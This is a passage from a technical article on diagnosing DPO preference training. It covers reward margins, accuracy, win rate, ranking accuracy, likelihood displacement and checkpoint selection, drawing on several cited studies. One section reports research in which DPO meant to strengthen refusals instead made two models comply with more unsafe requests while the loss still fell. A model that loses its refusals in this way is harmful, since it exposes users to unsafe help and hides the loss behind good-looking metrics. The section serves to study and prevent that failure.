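The margin gave a useful warning here because the pairs came from the policy itself. Most DPO runs use a fixed dataset, so the log covers only that dataset's responses, and the margin could keep growing after the policy had collapsed. Even with fresh pairs, the rule detects only collapse. If the policy's answers all became more flattering but remained varied, the margin would not have to fall.

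Fresh pairs also explain why both rewards rose. A policy's average implicit reward on its own samples is beta times its KL divergence from the reference model, so the midpoint of the two reward curves estimates that product. With the beta of 0.7 that Cha and Cho used, if the chosen reward were 9 and the rejected reward 5, the midpoint would be 7 and the KL divergence about 10 nats. This estimate doesn't work on a fixed dataset, because the responses aren't sampled from the current policy.

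### Win rate against accuracy and loss

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy and loss track output quality when the dataset is fixed. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models, and had 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers first did ordinary fine-tuning on the task, then trained each size with three losses and seven values of beta for one pass through the data. This gave 63 combinations of size, loss and beta.

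The three losses were DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. SLiC drops to zero once the margin reaches a threshold. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared each policy's summary with the one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order.

For all three losses, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Most runs with a loose constraint (a small beta) had their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the data, and then win rate fell while KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is only about 180 updates of 128 pairs each, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The position of the peak is approximate because only four intermediate checkpoints per run were evaluated.

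By that point, the policy had not trained on any pair more than once. Overfitting usually shows up as a gap between the training and held-out curves, caused by repeated exposure to the same examples. During a first pass, every batch is new to the policy when the trainer computes its loss, so the two curves should lie close together even if the outputs are getting worse.

The smallest model did worst, moving furthest from its reference model under the same constraints, with low win rates and signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none with the IPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues found similar humps for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dataset of dialogues.

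Rafailov and colleagues then plotted win rate against reward accuracy and against loss, measuring both on held-out data rather than the training pairs. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation when model sizes were pooled, but only because larger models both fit the preference data better and wrote better summaries. Within any one size, the correlation disappeared. The results for loss were similar.

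Two features of the experiment could hide a modest relationship. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints are hard to detect. The plots also pool runs with different betas, and the same change in probabilities gives a different loss at each beta. So the result is strong evidence against using accuracy or loss to choose between runs, but weaker evidence against using them to compare successive checkpoints of a single run.

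### Why a good fit can come with poor outputs

Rafailov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the way language models write, one token at a time. In their analysis, each possible next token $t$ has a value $Q(t)$, and the policy picks it with probability proportional to $e^{Q(t)/\beta}$. The value of a token includes an estimate of what the text after it could be worth:

$$\beta \log \sum_t e^{Q(t)/\beta}$$

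The sum runs over every token that could come next, and the result approaches the largest $Q$ as beta shrinks. Most of those tokens never appear at that point in the training data, so no annotation has corrected their values, and the largest may well be an overestimate. Any such error feeds into the values of earlier tokens.

Suppose two tokens from the data have values of 1.0 and 0.9, and a worthless token that the data never cover has an estimated value of 1.5. The policy picks the worthless token 46% of the time at a beta of 1 and 99% of the time at a beta of 0.1. It may still rank every pair in the dataset correctly. Rafailov and colleagues offer this as an interpretation of their results, and their correlation plots don't test it against other explanations.

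Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a more general reason. They set two conditions that a score for a language model must meet to respect the preference data. First, for a fixed prompt and a fixed pair of responses, one from the model and one from an opponent, the score must rise with the probability that annotators prefer the model's response. Second, if a model behaves one way 30% of the time and another way 70% of the time, its score must be the average of the scores for the two behaviors, weighted 30–70. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. They prove that only win rate, and variants of it that transform the preference probabilities without changing their order, meet both conditions.

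Accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second condition because it counts every pair equally, however rarely the policy would write either response. For example, a response with a log-probability of −58 has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²⁶, so the policy will practically never produce it. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that lowering the DPO loss does not necessarily raise win rate, and they recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

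A developer who worries about rare but disastrous answers could reject the second condition, since they may not want a score that weights behaviors by how often they occur. But this objection doesn't support using reward accuracy, which isn't computed from the answers the policy generates.

### When the margin grows but the ranking stays wrong

Reward accuracy is how often the preferred response gained more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. Ranking accuracy is how often the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, though they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Their reason is that a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, not from their ratio to the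 reference model's.

Chen and colleagues first measured this accuracy on published models. Most preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset with several human judgments per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B scored 42% each. The researchers calculated that perfect optimization of the DPO objective would have given about 99% at the median of the betas they considered. Length accounts for part of the shortfall, since chosen responses tend to be longer and every extra token lowers a text's probability. Averaging over tokens raises the two scores to 54% and 53%, still close to chance.

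To see how this happens, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using three random seeds for each. They tracked 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run, the loss fell and the margin grew steadily on all pairs except those that went from correct to incorrect. But when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly. Most of the margin growth came from pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise.

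Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the exact loss a pair must reach before its ranking flips. Let $c$ be the amount by which the reference model favors the rejected response:

$$c = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

Then the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The proof is short. Let $g$ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The reward margin equals

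$$\beta\,(g + c)$$

The ranking is correct exactly when $g \ge 0$, which is when the margin is at least $\beta c$. The loss falls as the margin grows, so this is the same as the loss being at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$.

In the invented pair used to illustrate the trainer's log, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 nats higher than the chosen one, so $c$ is 10. At a beta of 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.313 before the ranking flips. The policy's loss had only fallen to 0.403, so it still ranked the pair wrongly. If $c$ were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007.

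The required loss also depends on beta. For the pair with $c = 10$, raising beta to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.007, but the policy must still shift by 10 nats. A lower threshold therefore doesn't always mean a pair is harder to correct.

Average loss and reward accuracy can improve while ranking accuracy stays the same. For example, a reference model might rank half the pairs in a dataset correctly and half wrongly, each by 10 nats. If training then moves every pair 7 nats in the right direction, every reward margin is 0.7 at a beta of 0.1. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.403 and reward accuracy is 100%, but ranking accuracy stays at 50%.

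Yang and colleagues pointed out that the best policy under a KL penalty can still assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, so failing to flip a ranking isn't necessarily a fault.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Ranking accuracy can't replace judging outputs either. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia 2.8B model through one epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at various checkpoints. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early on, while the weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was also still falling then, so anyone waiting for it to rise would have trained for too long.

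In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying $c$ in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$, with nine values from 0 to 2. A factor of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a factor of 0 removes the reference model from the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when $\gamma$ was large. They speculate that when the trained model is far from the reference model, increasing the margin damages writing abilities it acquired in pretraining.

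Chen and colleagues trained on a single dataset, so the distance at which ranking accuracy and win rate diverge may not carry over to others. But a relationship that rises and then falls could explain part of what Rafailov and colleagues saw, because a plot that mixes the rising and falling phases of training can show almost no correlation between accuracy and win rate. The comparison is loose, because Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward accuracy and Chen and colleagues plotted ranking accuracy.

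### Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss

In most supervised learning, the standard defence against overtraining is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, checked how well this works for DPO. They mainly studied PEPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist overoptimization, with ordinary DPO as the baseline.

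One study trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback at a beta of 0.1, updating small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the full weights. After each epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared the trained model's answers to 805 prompts with the starting model's. For every base model, DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the best win rate, and higher evaluation losses were associated with better win rates.

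Barla and colleagues used one random seed, so the best epoch could change in a repeat. Their peak came much later than the one Rafailov and colleagues found, which was at a quarter of an epoch. The two studies differ in models, data, learning rates and use of adapters, and neither timing is a safe default for a new run.

The lowest test loss came too late in the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues followed. It can also come too early, because the loss penalizes overconfidence as well as wrong rankings. In the invented example below, two checkpoints rank the same 70% of held-out pairs correctly.

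| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the 70% ranked correctly | +0.85 | +3 |
| Margin on the 30% ranked wrongly | −0.85 | −3 |
| Reward accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average margin | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| Evaluation loss | 0.611 | 0.949 |

The evaluation loss rises by more than half, although the later checkpoint ranks the pairs just as well. Multiplying each of its margins by 0.28 would bring the loss back to 0.611 without changing the policy. This suggests testing a rising evaluation loss by multiplying all the margins at each checkpoint by the single positive constant that minimizes that checkpoint's loss, then comparing the minimized losses. If the rise disappears, the policy has become overconfident on held-out pairs but is no worse at predicting the annotators' choices. The test doesn't measure whether the policy's outputs have improved.

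### Two more runs from 2026

The margin was a poor guide in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026). Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customer-service requests with software tools. Each preference pair came from the point where two of the model's own attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, diverged. The successful attempt's action was the chosen response, and the failed attempt's action was the rejected one. This produced only 161 pairs.

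Tang compared 16 DPO configurations. Some lost abilities that the model had before training, yet had higher margins than the configurations that improved, so selecting for the highest margin would have favored models that had lost abilities. Tang found the sign of the chosen reward more useful than margin or accuracy for picking a checkpoint. The comparison covered only one model and one benchmark, so this finding is worth checking elsewhere before treating it as a rule.

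In an earlier attempt in the same project, Tang trained the model with a plain system prompt but deployed it with a longer one containing planning advice, and its performance on the tasks dropped. The training logs could not reveal this drop because margin, accuracy and loss measure the policy's behavior under the training prompts, and they can look good even when the policy performs poorly under different prompts in deployment.

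In another project, the curves and the outputs both improved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continued training of large models, describes two stages of DPO in which loss fell while accuracy and margin rose. The developers then tested the final checkpoint on tasks whose prompts they had excluded from DPO. They worried that DPO might improve single answers while narrowing the range of answers the model could produce, so they measured reward for different numbers of sampled responses per prompt. The final checkpoint earned higher reward than the starting model at every number of samples and in every group of tasks.

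This shows that good-looking curves can accompany real improvement, but not that the final checkpoint was the best. A run that peaked in quality halfway through and then lost part of its gain would also finish better than it started. Telling these cases apart requires evaluating intermediate checkpoints, as Rafailov et al. and Barla et al. did.

### What the curves can still reveal

The curves are useful for finding technical faults. If the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, the first loss should be 0.693. A clearly different value suggests that the two sets of log-probabilities come from different models or from differently formatted text. This can easily happen when researchers compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, as Barla and colleagues did to save time. If the prompt template changes afterward, the stored values no longer match the text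 given to the policy.

A loss that stays at 0.693 is normal early in the warm-up, when the learning rate is close to zero. If it stays there afterwards and the margin remains at zero, the weights are probably not changing. A very large margin means the policy has moved far from the reference model on the dataset's responses. At a beta of 0.1, a margin of 30 means that the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 300 nats. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the difference averages 3 nats per token, or a factor of about 20 in relative probability. A change that large is a good reason to read some outputs before training further.

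Memorization shows up when training goes beyond one epoch. During the first epoch, the training loss effectively measures performance on new pairs, as long as the dataset has no duplicates. From the second epoch on, the policy has already trained on each pair. A sudden drop in training loss at the start of one of these later epochs, without a matching drop in evaluation loss, means that the policy has memorized individual preference judgments.

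The training loss can also show whether the policy has memorized its labels. Suppose annotators would choose the better response in each pair 80% of the time. A policy that matched those odds exactly would have an average loss of 0.50, because it couldn't predict which 20% of the labels favored the worse response. A training loss of 0.1 on such data would mean that the policy had memorized individual labels. Few datasets record how often annotators agree, but relabelling a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate.

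Finding mislabelled pairs requires the margin of each pair, because the logged averages hide individual values. The best time to record it is the first pass through the data, when the margin depends only on what the policy has learned from other pairs. A strongly negative margin then means that training on other pairs has favoured the response labelled as rejected. The label may be wrong, or the pair may just be difficult. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs whose rankings were hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones, and that the easy pairs generally had less ambiguous labels. Someone has to read the flagged pairs to find the errors.

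Random labelling errors also limit accuracy on held-out pairs. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, a policy that ranks every pair correctly will score only 90%. A consistent error doesn't show up in the curves. If a data-processing script swaps the chosen and rejected responses throughout the training and held-out sets, DPO will train the policy towards the worse responses, but the loss will still fall and the margin and accuracy will still rise, as in a normal run.

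## Checking whether the chosen responses are losing probability

The reward margin grows when the chosen reward rises and the rejected one falls, but also when both fall and the rejected one falls faster. Both cases can produce the same DPO loss, but trainers log the two rewards separately, so the check requires no extra computation.

Each row of this invented table has a margin of 0.7 and a loss of 0.403 at a beta of 0.1.

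| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Chosen log-ratio (nats) | Probability of the chosen response, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +0.5 | +12 | 160,000 times higher |
| +0.2 | −0.5 | +2 | 7 times higher |
| −1.0 | −1.7 | −10 | 22,000 times lower |

These factors look dramatic because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small drops per token multiply into a large one. If the response in the last row has 200 tokens, each token became about 5% less likely on average. Dividing the chosen reward by beta and then by the number of tokens gives the average change in log probability per token, which is easier to judge.

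*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this drop in probability *likelihood displacement*. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The chosen reward can fall during training and still be positive. *ACPO* (2026) describes a DPO run on a model that handles both images and text, in which the chosen reward rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to about −25. *ACPO* treats the decline in the chosen reward as likelihood displacement. But under the definition above, the run as a whole had none, because at +2 the chosen responses had lost only some of their earlier gain and were still more probable than under the reference model.

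### Why a DPO step can lower the chosen response

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. To first order, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle \qquad \text{rejected: } \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

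Subtracting the change in the rejected log-probability from the change in the chosen one gives $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is positive whenever the gradients differ, so the margin grows. The chosen response can still lose probability. If $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the chosen log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one falls by 3, so the margin grows by 2. This happens only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

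The two responses' gradients often point in similar directions. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a positive inner product for 71.4% of the test pairs in UltraFeedback, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. In one quoted pair, both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the main difference is that the chosen one calls him the protagonist. In another, the two responses are identical, which does no harm because their gradients cancel.

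Earlier researchers had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training pairs, or the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt containing a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

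| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

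When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant the opposite of the preferred one. Results were similar for models trained without the initial fine-tuning.

The way a language model scores its next token explains this. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and the score of each token $z$ in the vocabulary is the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. This changes every token's score in proportion to the inner product of $W_z$ and that difference.

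In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate measures how affirmative a word is, and the second measures something that all short answers share. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 0), so they differ only in how affirmative they are. Moving $h$ by 2 in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. If the three words started with probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, they end with 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The log-ratio of "No" is now 2 nats above that of "Never", which lowers the loss, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

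### Finding the risky pairs

For responses of more than one token, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response to get $H_w$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_l$. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

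This score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. In the full theory, each inner product between hidden vectors has a coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to one. A dataset can be scored before any training, with a single pass of the model over it.

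To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Subsets with higher scores always caused more displacement. The highest-scoring subset caused severe displacement, while in the lowest-scoring one the chosen responses gained probability. Two simpler measures, edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden vectors, did not predict displacement.

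The raw score partly depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so a longer rejected response tends to produce a higher score. Filtering on the raw score would mostly keep pairs in which the chosen response is longer, which could teach the model to ramble. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version for filtering to avoid this.

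### Where the lost probability goes

The chosen reward doesn't show which responses gained probability. In the earlier three-response example, it fell by the same amount whether the third response was worthless or excellent.

Probability tends to collect on whichever output was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that when a gradient step pushes down one output of a softmax, the most likely of the other outputs gains probability. The effect is stronger when the rejected output is already improbable. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 on the scores pushes down the last token. The first token rises to 0.80. Because the rejected token started at only 0.01, nearly all of that gain comes from the middle two, which fall to 0.14 and 0.06.

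DPO also pushes the chosen response up. At the first position where the two responses differ, the upward and downward pushes cancel for the scores of all tokens except the two that differ. Later in the rejected response, the preceding text differs from that of the chosen response, so the downward push acts alone. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing down responses that are already very improbable teaches the model little about preferences but still redistributes probability, and proposes weakening the gradient on them.

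A result about the optimum shows how much displacement the DPO loss permits. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss follows from a variant of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that variant, moving probability to other responses costs nothing. Let $R$ be the highest reward of any response outside the data. At the optimum, a little more probability on a response $y$ in the dataset must be worth exactly as much as it would be on that outside response:

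$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) = R$$

Solving for the log-ratio gives $(r(x,y) - R)/\beta - 1$. If some response outside the data is at least as good as the chosen one, the chosen log-ratio is at most −1, so the chosen response keeps at most 37% of its original probability. If $R$ exceeds the chosen response's reward by 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratio is −6. The difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios still matches the DPO target. The proof applies to optimal policies, and a real training run may stop well before reaching one.

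Next-token probabilities can also help detect overoptimization. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the ten are about equally likely. During DPO, entropy first rose as alternatives caught up with the tokens of the chosen responses. Shi and colleagues interpret its later fall as the alternatives overtaking those tokens and taking most of the probability. Quality, as judged by a reward model, often peaked when entropy began to fall. With a hinge loss similar to SLiC's, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank and the outputs became more random.

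These measurements don't show whether the responses that gained probability are good. Razin and colleagues write that it is difficult in general to describe which responses gain. The direct way to find out is to sample from the policy on the prompts whose chosen responses lost the most probability, and read the samples next to the chosen responses.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues showed this harm in safety training, where good and bad responses are easy to tell apart. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

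DPO training on these pairs was meant only to increase refusals. It lowered the DPO loss but made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, as in the "No" and "Never" example but with whole sentences. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and probability shifted to answers that complied. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell, so the chosen reward would have been negative even though the falling loss suggested that training was going well.

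Refusal rates rose instead of dropping when Razin and colleagues filtered the data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

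This dataset was unusually prone to displacement, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) predicts more harm in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct, so the probability a chosen response loses has few other correct responses to move to.

### When a fall accompanies improvement

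Rafailov and colleagues argue that some decline is normal and even necessary. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, the average chosen log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy (the forward KL), so it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each. One answer has a true quality of 1 and the other three have 0.5. The chosen responses are spread evenly over the four answers. Training then raises the best answer's probability to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.1 each. Expected quality rises from 0.625 to 0.85, but the average chosen log-ratio is 0.25 × log 2.8 + 0.75 × log 0.4 = −0.43.

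In their summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this estimated divergence, measured on held-out data. Win rate rose at first, then fell once the chosen responses had lost more than a certain amount of probability. The sign doesn't help locate that threshold because the estimate is negative on both sides of it.

Shi and colleagues also found that outputs were best when the probability of the chosen responses, and the gap between chosen and rejected, were at intermediate values rather than at their highest. Factual recall was an exception, because models that kept the chosen responses more probable answered more trivia questions correctly. A fall in probability that is acceptable for a writing assistant might therefore be too large for a question-answering system.

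The DPO-Shift method allows a more direct test because it controls how far the chosen log-probability falls. It multiplies the rejected reward in the loss by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. In the gradient calculation above, the change in the chosen log-probability becomes $\|g_w\|^2 - f\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$. With the same example gradients, lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the fall in the chosen log-probability from 1 to 0, but also cuts the growth of the margin from 2 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on Llama 3 8B, where a smaller $f$ kept the chosen responses more probable but lowered reward accuracy on test pairs.

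Protecting the probability of the chosen responses did not reliably improve the outputs. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, Llama scored 6.51 with ordinary DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. At $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a difference of 1.4 nats per token. Yet at that setting Llama scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below its DPO score, and a second model, Qwen 2 7B, scored the same as it did with DPO. In a separate comparison, a judge did prefer DPO-Shift when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge could see the chosen response and was told to consider how close the answers were to it.

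Programming provides another case in which a model improved while the chosen responses lost probability. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct programs written by GPT-4o. They then ran DPO with more GPT-4o programs as the chosen responses and failed programs from various models as the rejected ones. They measured the change in log-probability on a fixed set of 512 prompts. The success rate before DPO was 60.2%.

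| Source of rejected programs | Average chosen log-ratio (nats) | Success rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B model | −6.67 | 62.5% |
| 1.5B model | −10.92 | 62.0% |
| 3B model | −10.19 | 62.6% |
| 7B model | −8.80 | 61.6% |
| 14B model before fine-tuning | −8.23 | 59.6% |
| 14B model after fine-tuning | −6.79 | 58.2% |

The chosen responses lost probability in all six runs, but four of the runs improved, so requiring a positive chosen reward would have ruled out even the best model. The first and last runs had almost the same average log-ratio but opposite outcomes.

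### The tool-calling runs

The main evidence for watching the sign of the chosen reward comes from Tang's 16 tool-calling configurations of Qwen3.5-9B, tested on tau2-bench, which simulates airline, retail, telecom and banking customers. Configurations with a positive chosen reward improved, while those with a negative one forgot earlier skills. The paper gives training numbers for three of the 16. The rejected rewards below are the chosen reward minus the margin.

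| | Deployed | Overfit | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Training steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Rejected reward | −2.80 | −4.21 | −6.21 |
| Margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Reward accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Result | airline, retail and banking improved | banking fell to 0.01 | airline and retail skills lost |

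The deployed configuration raised the average score over all 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355. The airline score rose from 0.667 to 0.713 and the retail score from 0.289 to 0.319, while the telecom score barely changed. The catastrophic configuration had the largest margin and the highest reward accuracy of the three configurations.

If the logged rewards include beta, as they do in most trainers, the chosen log-ratios are +0.15, −1.4 and −7.7 nats. Tang's formula for the chosen reward leaves beta out, so the logged values may already be in nats, but the signs are the same either way. So the best of the three runs left the correct actions about as likely as before and made the wrong ones less likely.

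We can't tell from these numbers whether the sign of the chosen reward matters apart from the amount of training. The first two configurations differ only in that the second trained for 50 more steps, and the third also had a higher learning rate and a smaller beta. Picking the configuration with the smallest margin would have selected the same one. The banking collapse also involves only a few tasks. Before DPO, the agent scored 0.058 on 97 banking tasks, equivalent to between five and six successes, and a score of 0.01 is about one.

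### What makes the sign informative

The summarization and tool-calling results conflict less than they seem to, because the two projects started from different reference models. Let $p$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Adding and subtracting $\log p$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

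The average chosen reward is positive exactly when the policy is closer than the reference model to the source of the chosen responses. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses makes its distance from that source small, so the average can be only slightly positive, and almost any change to the policy makes it negative. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned their reference model this way. Cai and colleagues' setup was approximately the same, since their reference model had learned from the same teacher that wrote the chosen programs.

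Tang's chosen actions came from the model's own successful attempts, and the reference model had no extra training on them. If successful actions have 25% of the reference model's probability at some decision point, selecting only those actions gives a first term of −log 0.25, or 1.39 nats. A policy that learned to do this could therefore have a clearly positive chosen reward. A negative value means that the policy has become less likely, on average, to repeat successful actions that the model could already produce. A tool call has few good substitutes, whereas a post has many good summaries and a problem has many correct programs. The refusal experiment fits the same pattern, since its chosen responses also came from the model. This account is consistent with the results, but none of these experiments tested it.

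A negative chosen log-ratio need not mean damage, even when the reference model had no fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Pipano and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with summaries of Reddit posts at a beta of 0.01. After one epoch, the chosen responses had lost probability, but the policy still won 51.8% of comparisons with the starting model. It won 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four, as the average chosen log-ratio kept falling, so in this run the size of the fall was a better sign of damage than the fact that it was negative. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later one.

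A positive or flat chosen reward doesn't rule out problems either, particularly if the loss contains a term that keeps it from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies DPO with an added SFT term and finds that the models lost ability on some tasks even though the chosen reward stayed flat. Because the SFT term makes the chosen reward part of what training optimizes, the reward is a weaker independent sign of trouble.

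The evidence for "keep the chosen reward above zero" as a general rule comes from one model, one benchmark and one set of 161 pairs. Tang chose the checkpoint using the same tasks that supplied the training pairs, and reported no error bars. The rule is most plausible when the chosen responses come from the model itself, few other responses would be acceptable and the loss has no SFT term. In other cases, a negative chosen reward is a reason to sample from the policy, especially if the reward keeps falling.

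The average can also hide which responses fell. In the programming runs, Cai and colleagues found that on only 5% to 13% of prompts did the chosen response keep at least its original probability while the rejected one lost some. The average chosen log-ratio had almost no correlation with improvement (0.02), but runs that preserved more of the chosen responses tended to fail on fewer of the problems the model could solve before training (correlation −0.72). With so few runs, the second correlation is only suggestive, but the share of chosen responses with a negative log-ratio is easy to log alongside the average.

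## Testing the implicit reward on unfamiliar responses against an explicit reward model

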